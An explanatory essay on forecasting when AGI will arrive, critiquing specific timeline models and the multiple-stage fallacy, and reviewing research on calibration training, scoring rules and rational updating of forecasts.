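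The model also added a second acceleration, from AI helping with AI research, to both kinds of curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

The authors preferred their other method, which started from the date when AI would reach a very high score on RE-Bench. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulations used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgment. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up had listed those dates. A reader could still easily have thought the fitted curve produced the forecast.

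Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several criticisms and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He agreed that a graph the team had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output. But he defended the accelerating curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He said that without that curve, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, though the probability would still be above 10% on the team's other assumptions.

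Lifland also defended publishing a flawed model. Some important factors have no good data, and a forecaster who leaves them out is making an assumption too. He considered the model the "least bad" one available, and thought publishing it made the team's reasoning transparent and gave others something to criticise and improve. When he asked which model titotal would use instead, titotal declined to offer one and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland largely agreed about plans, but pointed out that choosing them still requires a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

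The critique is evidence for Lifland's point about transparency, since titotal could find the errors only because the team had released its code. The defence that the model is the least bad one is weaker, because that is a reason to look at it first but not a guide to how much to believe it. Many people also saw only the scenario and a chart.

Some evidence also suggests that the date came before the model. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. In his reply to titotal, Lifland said that one purpose of the model was "to justify the timelines in AI 2027". However, his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028.

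The team's next version shows how much uncertainty the first one had left out. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that modelling improvements moved the median for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly through changes to how it models AI speeding up AI research. These improvements changed the authors' views more than all the new evidence since April 2025. It also says that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Part of the delay had reversed by April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

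In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that disagreement about the accelerating curve can lead to "vastly different predictions". They added two other methods of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

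Using three methods is only a small reason to trust the forecast more, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, three methods provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Lifland and his coauthors concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of a simplified version before setting his inputs for the speed-up method.

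### Ten steps to less than 1%

A model can also make AGI look too unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work at or below human cost. They list ten conditions for its arrival by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Probability |
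|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
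| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, largely because there are ten conditions. If a forecaster gave each one 60%, the product would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. At 80% each, it would be 11%.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such products the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, as van Gelder (2016) explains in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, according to Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Having passed four stages, Trump was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

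AI progress could have the same pattern. Suppose there is an even chance that building AGI turns out to be easy, in which case each of ten conditions has a 90% chance. If it turns out to be hard, each has a 30% chance. Each condition on its own still has a 60% chance, but the chance of all ten is

0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%

This is nearly thirty times the 0.6% for independent conditions. To reach that figure by multiplying, a forecaster would have to assign 60% to the first condition, 75% to the second, 84% to the third and close to 90% to the rest. Most people probably don't raise their estimates that quickly when they are only imagining that the earlier conditions have been met.

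Ted Sanders replied to critics that the paper does use conditional probabilities. For example, its 46% for chips and power would have been much lower without the earlier successes. One reader doubted that the authors had conditioned their estimates enough, since they based their 10% chance of a depression on historical rates, which may not apply when AI is about to automate most work. Another told Sanders that the authors sometimes assumed AGI already existed when estimating dangers that could prevent it, such as engineered pandemics.

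Paul Christiano raised an objection that still applies when the probabilities are conditional. He compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. That gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, but the right answer is 50%, because a high number can make up for a low one. Similarly, better algorithms can make up for expensive chips. Christiano thought most of the paper's factors make AGI harder without ruling it out, so a forecaster should add up their effects on the date instead of multiplying their probabilities.

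The list may also omit some routes. Christiano's main example was AI that can't yet do physical work but can automate research, and so helps to invent the robots and chips. Suppose there are ten conditions, each with a 60% chance of being met, and another route gets around a failed condition half the time. Each step then has an 80% chance of success, and the chance of passing all ten rises from 0.6% to 11%. Sanders asked critics to name the missing routes and supply their own probabilities. He expected AI to speed up research only in line with existing trends, because a shortage of computing power would hold back even unlimited free labour. He agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

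Listing many routes can mislead in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If ten independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, there is an 89% chance that at least one works.

Sanders also said that "our uncertainty about the future" made the product small. But uncertainty about each step should not by itself make a forecaster 99.6% sure of the result. A person who gives each of ten steps a moderate probability has, without noticing, made a very confident prediction that they won't all happen.

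Part of the disagreement was about the milestone. Sanders thought AGI was far more likely than transformative AGI by 2043. The paper also gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100.

Events since 2023 bear mainly on the conditions about algorithms, running costs and chip production. AI has solved major open problems in mathematics, models can finish software tasks that take a person a week, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. The running-cost estimate relied on a high figure for the computation in a human brain. Sanders said that dividing that figure by 10 to 100 would raise the 16% estimate by 10 to 20 percentage points. Progress in software is much weaker evidence about robots or learning physical jobs.

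The conditions about wars, pandemics and depressions together had a 60% chance of holding over twenty years. If the yearly risk is constant, three and a half years without such a setback raises that only slightly, to about 65%. If a reader uses this figure and also raises algorithms to 95%, running costs to 36% and chip production to 70%, the final answer becomes 2.4%, which is six times the original but still very low. Anyone who finds that implausible has to question the multiplication itself as well as the inputs.

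In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method in general. He says it works fairly well for businesses estimating what share of people who see an advertisement will eventually buy something, and he thinks a couple of failures are too few to condemn it. The comparison is limited because a business can measure how many customers pass each step, but nobody has seen an AGI project pass all ten.

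### Checks for any model

The quickest way to check a timeline model is to replace its assumed curve with a simpler one. For Lifland's ten-year threshold, assuming steady doubling times instead of shrinking ones lengthens the wait from 37 months to 73. A reader who removed the acceleration from the December 2025 version did not get an Automated Coder until 2042. When a result depends this much on the curve's shape, the evidence for that shape deserves more attention than the thousands of simulations that use it.

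Another check is to give the model only older data and see what it would have predicted for today. METR's 80% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was 15 minutes. These are the predictions for fourteen months later, before any separate allowance for AI speeding up research:

| Assumption | 80% horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1 hour |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2.2 hours |
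| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 2.9 hours |
| METR's measurement | 3.1 hours |

The disputed curve predicted best. But METR's measurements are uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, so the steady 4.5-month doubling is still possible, and a steady doubling every 3.9 months would have fitted perfectly. Forty-five months after the start, the 3.9-month curve reaches a horizon of less than five working months, while the accelerating curve reaches infinity. A good prediction over one year is weak evidence for choosing between them.

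A reader can also test a model's method on events whose outcome is known. Christiano asked whether multiplying steps would have worked on historical examples, and Sanders mentioned his success in a technology forecasting tournament, though he advised against giving it much weight. Suppose that in December 2024 someone had listed six things AI needed to solve a famous mathematics problem by late 2026, and had given each a 50% chance. Multiplying them would have given a 1.6% chance of AI solving such a problem, and AI did solve one. The test should also include predicted breakthroughs that never came, because a method that always gives low probabilities will look very accurate on those.

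The last check is to ask which result would have made the author doubt the model. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder was at most five years away. The new model gave later dates, and he mostly followed it, which is some evidence that he was not just looking for confirmation. Forecasters who wrote down a direct answer before running a model should check the inputs just as carefully when the result matches that answer as when it doesn't. Someone who expects 2030 and looks for mistakes only when the model gives 2060 will correct only the errors that make the date too late.

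## Calibration training, scoring and other exercises

Checking a model's inputs doesn't help much if the forecaster puts too narrow a range on each of them. Psychologists have tested several exercises to correct this habit. Most work by making people less confident, which helps only those who were overconfident. None of the trials described here involved AGI dates, so a forecaster has to judge whether better calibration on questions about football scores or city populations would carry over.

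### Training with feedback

In calibration training, people answer many questions, say how sure they are, and then compare their confidence with how often they were right. The largest trial was part of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. The project's researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online groups of about fifteen, and to take a one-hour course or no course.

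The course told people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions (including their own at different times) and to use statistical models where they could. It warned against both overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a practice test with feedback. The table shows average confidence minus the share of forecasts that were right, in percentage points:

| | No training | Training |
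|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Working in a team | 2.8 | 0.7 |

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across four years of tournaments. The benefit lasted through each year's forecasting, which ran for about nine months.

These forecasters were nearly calibrated even without training, so the trial doesn't show what an hour of training would do for someone whose 80% ranges contain the truth half the time. Training also didn't eliminate false certainty. In all four groups, accuracy dipped among the most confident forecasts, and events that people called certain happened only 84% of the time. People with two or three years of tournament experience were no better calibrated than those with one.

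Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* is a better test of whether training improves ranges. In the study, 70 Canadian intelligence analysts spent three to four hours on a commercial course of videos, practice tests and feedback. Before and after the course, they gave 90% ranges for the populations of large cities and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Their ranges improved a great deal but remained too narrow. The published averages imply that even after the course, the ranges contained the true population at most about 77% of the time.

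The analysts were underconfident on the true-or-false statements before the course and more underconfident after it. Improvement on one task was unrelated to improvement on the other, although both were about city populations. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly lowered people's confidence and did little to help them recognise when they were likely to be right. The study had no untrained comparison group, and it can't show how long the gain lasts because most analysts took the second test within five days.

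A forecaster should check ranges and probabilities separately. Someone whose 80% ranges are too narrow should widen them, but that is no reason to cut a well-supported 90% probability to 75%.

Shorter and cheaper training has had mixed results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's harder training modestly reduced overconfidence. The training questions were not about football, which is some evidence that the skill can carry over, but the researchers call the result only a proof of concept. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023), people received automatic feedback on their own forecasts of baseball games and of a game like blackjack. The feedback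 lowered their confidence, which improved calibration in the blackjack experiment.

*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. Some learned only whether each answer was right, while others also received a score and a summary of their over- or underconfidence. Neither group became better calibrated in either experiment.

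The effect of training on overconfidence may depend on the kind of feedback. In 2000, Eric Stone and Ryan Opel found that telling people how their confidence compared with their accuracy reduced overconfidence. Teaching people more about the subject made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also more overconfident. Reading more about AI could have the same effect on a forecaster who never checks past predictions.

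### Giving every period a probability

A person who names a range has to think of only two dates. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, instead divided all the possible answers into intervals and asked people for the probability of each, adding up to 100%. They then calculated a 90% range from those probabilities and compared it with ranges that people had named directly:

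| Question | Named ranges containing the truth | Calculated ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| Year in which a US president was first elected | 54% | 77% |

The calculated ranges were no better centred. For the presidents, they did better because they were twice as wide, at 36 years instead of 18. In the Pittsburgh experiment, people also estimated the low and high ends separately. This method had helped in earlier research, but here the ranges it produced contained the truth no more often than ordinary ones.

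*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) reports ten studies in which people predicted football results or other participants' preferences. The studies had some people assign probabilities to all the intervals of possible outcomes, then measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Hu and Simmons expected the exercise to make people less confident, but it usually made them slightly more confident. They also suspected that people gave every interval some probability merely because it was on the page. In two of the studies, more than 60% of the people who first marked which outcomes were possible later gave some probability to outcomes they had left unmarked.

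Most people put more than half of their probability close to their first guess. Hu and Simmons think that seeing so much probability there convinced people that their guess had been right. The far-fetched options may also have made the favourite seem more likely. Haran and colleagues had found that people gave wider ranges after practising with intervals, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this result.

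The two sets of results are compatible, since Hu and Simmons also found that the calculated ranges were usually wider than the named ones. A forecaster can use the exercise to produce a wider range but shouldn't trust the feeling of confidence that follows it. Suppose someone who would have said "2028 to 2035" fills in this table:

| Period in which the milestone arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
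| 2027–2028 | 15% |
| 2029–2030 | 20% |
| 2031–2035 | 30% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% |
| 2046–2075 | 10% |
| Later or never | 10% |

The 80% interval now runs from spring 2028 to the end of 2075. Moving 10 percentage points from the last two rows to earlier ones would bring the end of the interval forward to 2045, so the forecaster should check whether they really believe the probabilities in those two rows. The choice of periods also affects the answer. In the Washington experiment, people gave narrower ranges when the same span of temperatures was divided into twenty intervals instead of ten. Repeating the exercise on another day with different periods will show how much they affect the forecaster's estimate.

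In a related exercise, people judge how likely a given range is to contain the true value. Haran and colleagues describe research in which people assigned less than 90% probability to ranges that others had produced as 90% ranges. In a version called adaptive interval assessment, a person judges a range, receives a wider or narrower one, and continues until their probability matches the target. This reduced overconfidence, but people went back to narrow ranges as soon as they had to set the endpoints themselves. Forecasters would therefore need to repeat the exercise for every new estimate.

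### Arguing against an estimate

Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1980 that people became less confident in an answer after writing down evidence against it. The exercise can also weaken an anchor. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer gave car experts a high or low suggested value for a used car. The suggestion affected the experts' own valuations much less when the researchers first asked them why that value might be wrong.

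Just telling people to keep an open mind probably isn't enough. In Hu and Simmons' studies, people who only marked which outcomes were possible did not become consistently less confident. People who became less confident after filling in a distribution often said they had noticed a possibility they had missed. A forecaster who has just read "2027" should therefore look for specific reasons why that date is a poor guide, such as the time needed to build data centres or a test that AI systems still fail.

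Forecasters should consider reasons for both earlier and later dates. Someone with a median of 2032 who lists only causes of delay will move the date later without learning whether 2032 was too early. They could list three reasons for arrival before 2029 and three for arrival after 2045, and then reconsider the probability they give each period.

In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, people assume that their judgment has turned out wrong and explain why. To apply this to a timeline, a forecaster writes two stories, one in which the milestone still hasn't arrived by 2045 and one in which it arrives next year. If either story is easy to write and the forecast gave it almost no chance, the range needs to be wider. But a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, so the forecaster should estimate its probability separately from how easily it came to mind.

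Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found in 2010 that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. They did not test whether the lower confidence was better justified. The analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study learned the premortem along with several other techniques, so nobody can tell how much it contributed. Kelly and Mandel point out that a premortem may also lower the confidence of people who were already well calibrated or underconfident.

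The same course taught the equivalent bet. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. They imagine choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if it does and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times in ten. If they prefer the wheel, their real probability is below 90%, so the upper end of their range should be later than 2040. They adjust the date until the two bets seem equally good. For AGI, it helps to imagine that somebody already knows the date and will pay today, because money might be worth much more or less in a world with AGI.

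A person can also make a second estimate and average it with the first. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested this in 2009 with the dates of historical events, and found that averaging helped more when people assumed their first answer was wrong and thought about why before giving the second. The Good Judgment Project's course also recommended averaging one's own estimates, but the trial didn't test that advice separately.

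Averaging two estimates from the same person helps less when their errors are correlated, as with forecasts from different people. If each estimate has a standard deviation of eight years and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard deviation of 8 × √((1 + 0.8)/2), or about 7.6 years. Averaging also doesn't correct a shared bias toward dates that are too early or too late.

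### AI models as a check

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on whether people could learn calibration by watching an AI system. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They first practised on 100 images with the correct answers. On the next 100, they saw an AI classifier's prediction after each of their own judgments. Finally, they took a test with no help.

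The classifier was about 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy justified because it had been trained on human judgments. Another group saw corrected probabilities, which were above 90% or below 10% for most images. The third group saw only whether it classified each image as cancerous.

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to 20 (the square roots of the published calibration errors, 0.063 and 0.041). All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. The better-calibrated group had become less certain in general, but had not learned which images to be less certain about.

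Hegeman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people's confidence moved toward that of the AI they worked with, which worsened calibration for the majority who were already overconfident. Participants did one task in one session, with an image classifier rather than a chatbot, so the result may not apply to AI timelines. If it does, an assistant that sounds very sure could worsen an overconfident forecaster's calibration. An assistant that always sounds doubtful isn't a general solution, because it could make an underconfident person even less confident.

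AI models now forecast well enough to be worth consulting. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The comparison extrapolates from superforecasts collected in 2024. A system also needs only 50 days to reach the main leaderboard, so the evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly and doesn't show that these systems can predict when AGI will arrive.

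An AI model's date for AGI can easily become an anchor because it looks like the result of a calculation. The model may be repeating forecasts from its training data or a web search, possibly ones the user has already read. Suppose a user's median is 2038, the model gives 2030, and the user moves to 2034. If 2030 came from a forecast the user had already considered, they have moved four years without new evidence.

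It is safer to use the model first as a critic. After writing down a private estimate, the forecaster can ask the model for missing scenarios, arguments on both sides and contradictions between the forecaster's probabilities, without revealing their date or asking for the model's. If they then want the model's estimate, they should ask for a full distribution and its sources, and give it no extra weight for being precise.

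### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a correct forecast of 100% and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Like the Brier score, it is a "proper" rule, which means people can expect to score best by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of −0.61 for saying 30%, but −0.76 for saying 10%.

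Suppose a narrow forecast gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 1% chance in 2034, while a broad forecast gives it a 12% chance in 2028 and a 5% chance in 2034.

| Year of arrival | Narrow forecast's score | Broad forecast's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | ln 0.40 = −0.92 | ln 0.12 = −2.12 | Narrow ahead by 1.20 |
| 2034 | ln 0.01 = −4.61 | ln 0.05 = −3.00 | Broad ahead by 1.61 |

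If these are the only two outcomes and 2028 has probability p, the narrow forecast has the better expected score when 1.20p > 1.61(1 − p), or when p is above about 57%. The threshold is higher than 50% because the narrow forecaster loses more by being wrong than they gain by being right.

The 57% figure favors the narrow forecast because that forecast put 41% of its total probability on 2028 and 2034, while the broad one put only 17% on them and the rest on other dates. If both forecasters had known that only those two years were possible, they would have scaled their probabilities up to total 100%, giving 98% and 2% for the narrow forecast and 71% and 29% for the broad one. The narrow forecast would then do better only if 2028 had a probability above about 88%. A fair comparison of two timelines has to include every possible date, including "never".

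The log score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more than the Brier score does. On the 2022 tournament's question about Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% get Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, which look similarly bad. Their log scores are −3.77 and −2.45, a difference of 1.32, because the experts gave the event nearly four times the probability.

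Scoring provides a record, but Martin and Mandel's experiments suggest it may not teach much by itself. The Good Judgment Project gave all its forecasters Brier scores and leaderboards, so the trial can't show whether these helped.

### Scoring before the event happens

A forecaster doesn't have to wait for AGI to get a first score. Every date that passes without it is an outcome, and the forecast gave that outcome a probability. If F is the chance that the forecast gave to arrival by today, the score so far is ln(1 − F). The next table fills in the earlier years of the two forecasts, both made at the start of 2026:

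| No arrival by the end of | Narrow: chance of "not yet" | Broad: chance of "not yet" | Broad forecast's lead in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90% | 96% | 0.06 |
| 2027 | 65% | 88% | 0.30 |
| 2028 | 25% | 76% | 1.11 |
| 2029 | 10% | 66% | 1.89 |

Each row replaces the one before it, because adding the rows together would count the same years without the milestone several times. To score year by year, the forecaster uses the chance of getting through each year without the milestone, given that it hadn't arrived earlier. For the narrow forecast, that chance for 2028 is 25/65, or 38%. The logarithms of these yearly chances add up to the score in the table. If the milestone arrives in 2028, the final score is the logarithm of the 40% originally given to that year.

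The scores also show that one year without the predicted AI proves little about a forecast. The broad forecast gave only 1.07 times as much probability as the narrow one to the AI not arriving by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast rated 2028 the most likely year for TED-AI but still gave a 73% chance that TED-AI would not arrive by the end of that year, so the forecast would lose only 0.31 points if 2029 began without it.

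Until the milestone arrives, this method always favours later forecasts. Someone who says AGI is impossible gets a perfect score every year, then a score of minus infinity if it is built. The running score can show when an early forecast has used up much of its probability, but it can't show that a late forecast is right.

### Whether practice on short questions carries over

The main objection to all these exercises is that calibration depends on feedback, and nobody gets repeated feedback on the date of AGI. Kelly and Mandel note that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are very well calibrated, and all of them quickly learn whether they were right. The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 114 days on average. Moore and colleagues also describe two older training studies, one of which had 22 sessions of an hour each. The gains in these studies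 faded and carried over only a little to other tasks.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did, despite their good records on elections and wars. The two groups also disagreed about long-run risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, barely changed either group's views.

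Studies of long-range forecasts are rare because researchers must wait decades for the answers. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, of changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues say the study undercuts the common belief that accuracy always falls as the time horizon gets longer.

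That is mildly encouraging for long-range forecasting in general, but the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change. A forecaster who expected most borders to stay where they were would have done well over 25 years, while expecting AI to stay the same would have failed within three.

Older technology forecasts are plentiful, but they provide limited evidence about calibration. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too vague to score, or depend on information that nobody can now find. Even a precise forecast may not be enough to judge calibration. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, close to the real figure of about 6.1 billion, but without a range or a probability nobody can tell whether the forecaster was overconfident.

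Short-term questions about AI are the best available substitute for questions about AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues say AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, and recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. A forecaster can practice privately by giving 80% ranges for next year's time horizons, AI company revenue, chip production and use of AI at work. These questions share some causes with AGI, so they can reveal a tendency to expect progress too early or too late that trivia would miss. They should cover several subjects, because one new model may raise ten benchmark scores at once.

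A forecaster needs to answer a fair number of questions to test for overconfidence. Suppose someone's 80% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time, and they answer twenty unrelated questions. Twelve or fewer correct ranges would be good evidence of overconfidence, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about 3% of the time. But this person has only a 58% chance of scoring that low, so a score of 14 or 15 wouldn't rule out overconfidence.

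If the record shows that a forecaster's 80% ranges contained the outcome only 60% of the time, the forecaster can estimate how much to widen them. On a bell curve, the middle 60% extends 0.84 standard deviations each way and the middle 80% extends 1.28, so the ranges need to be about 1.52 times as wide. For a lognormal timeline, the forecaster uses this number as an exponent on the ratio between each end of the range and the median. For example, if the median is 6 years and the 80% interval is 3 to 12 years, each end differs from the median by a factor of 2. Raising 2 to the power of 1.52 gives 2.9, so the new interval is about 2 to 17 years.

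This correction assumes the forecaster is equally overconfident about next year and the 2030s. The New York Fed's comparison of economic forecasts suggests that people underestimate their uncertainty more when they forecast further ahead, so an upper end of 17 years may still be too early. The correction also leaves the median unchanged, so it doesn't help a forecaster whose past estimates mostly missed in the same direction.

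## Revising an estimate as evidence arrives

Forecasters revise their timelines as new AI models and measurements appear, and their own earlier number can become an anchor. Suppose someone said 2035 last year and now sees evidence that supports 2030. They may move only to 2033, then to 2031 a few months later, without learning anything new in between. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and change their estimate too much after every model release. The same person can do both, since people in experiments tend to infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence.

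AI forecasters have had plenty of chances to make either mistake. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes how podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year. By the time he published it, opinion was already swinging back. To tell whether such swings are mistakes, we need to know what a rational series of forecasts looks like.

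### The rule for a fixed date

A forecaster's current probability for a question such as "Will AGI exist by the end of 2030?" should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 30% who expects to be at 40% on average next month already has reason to say 40%. Statisticians call a series that obeys this rule a martingale. The expected next revision is always zero, even after an upward one, so successive revisions are uncorrelated.

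An anchored forecaster breaks this rule. Suppose news justifies moving from 20% to 60%, but the forecaster moves only half the remaining distance at each review. With no further news, they will say 40%, then 50%, then 55%, and anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the next revision. A forecaster who overreacts instead tends to reverse part of each jump later.

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that the rule restricts only the average change, so one direction can still be more likely than the other. Lewis imagines a forecaster who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Good news would raise this to 63%, and bad news would lower it to 54%. These average 60% only if good news is twice as likely as bad, so the forecaster should expect to raise the estimate two times in three.

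When a question has a deadline, the probability of a yes often falls as time passes without the event. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year, about 6.7%, which puts the median ten years away. The chance of arrival within four years is 24%. If a year passes without the milestone, three years remain and the chance falls to 19%. The forecaster has a 93% chance of making this downward revision. In the other 7% of cases, the milestone arrives and the probability rises to 100%, so the expected change in the forecast is zero.

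Lewis was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis accepts that updating too slowly can cause this pattern but shows that good forecasting can too.

### Why median dates slip

The martingale rule doesn't apply to median dates. If a milestone has a constant chance of about 7% a year, the median date stays ten years away until the milestone arrives. A forecaster who says 2036 in 2026 should say 2038 in 2028 if it hasn't arrived, even if they made no mistake and saw no sign that AI progress had slowed.

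Early arrivals don't fully offset this drift. The milestone has a 13% chance of arriving within the two years, on average about nine years before the original median. In the other 87% of cases, the median moves two years later. The expected change in the median is 0.87 × 2 − 0.13 × 9, or a little over half a year later. The mean date doesn't drift this way. It starts further away, at 14.4 years, so an early arrival moves it by enough to offset the delays.

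How far the median slips depends on the shape of the forecaster's distribution. All three forecasts below start with a median ten years away:

| Shape of the distribution | Chance of arrival within two years | Change in median after two uneventful years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 13% | 2 years later |
| Lognormal, with a 90% chance within 40 years | 7% | 1 year later |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years | 0.4% | 5 days later |

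If a forecaster with the bell curve moves their median two years later after two quiet years, they must have learned something, changed their method or found that their original range was too narrow. The passage of time alone can't explain the change.

### What a one-way series can prove

Economists have used the martingale rule to test whether people change their minds too much or too little. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement until the answer is known equals the uncertainty at the start.

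Their example is the chance that two coin tosses will both give heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

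Augenblick and Rabin show that very large movements in a single series of estimates can be strong evidence of irrationality, but that very small movements in a single series cannot. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 90% in tiny steps may be anchored, or may have received many small pieces of supporting evidence. The test is even weaker when a forecaster publishes only an expected value, such as an average date. Any series of expected values, however erratic, would be likely under some set of beliefs, so judging it also requires knowing how wide the forecaster's distribution was.

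A critic needs many questions to show that a forecaster updates too slowly. Lewis suggests checking whether the forecaster's first predictions are well calibrated while their later ones on each question become increasingly underconfident. Another check is whether each revision correlates with the one before it. If the true correlation were 0.3, a forecaster would need about 43 pairs of revisions on unrelated questions to have just a 50% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, and hardly anyone has revised that many AI forecasts.

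Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. They found 20% more movement in the forecasts than the reduction in uncertainty justified, which means that these forecasters, at least, revised their estimates too much on average.

### Metaculus and the expert panel

The Metaculus forecast for AGI is the best-known example of a drifting forecast. According to 80,000 Hours, the expected wait fell from 50 years in 2020 to five years by 2024. Metaculus combines many people's forecasts, so there is no single stated reason for the fall, but 80,000 Hours says ChatGPT led many forecasters to shorten their estimates.

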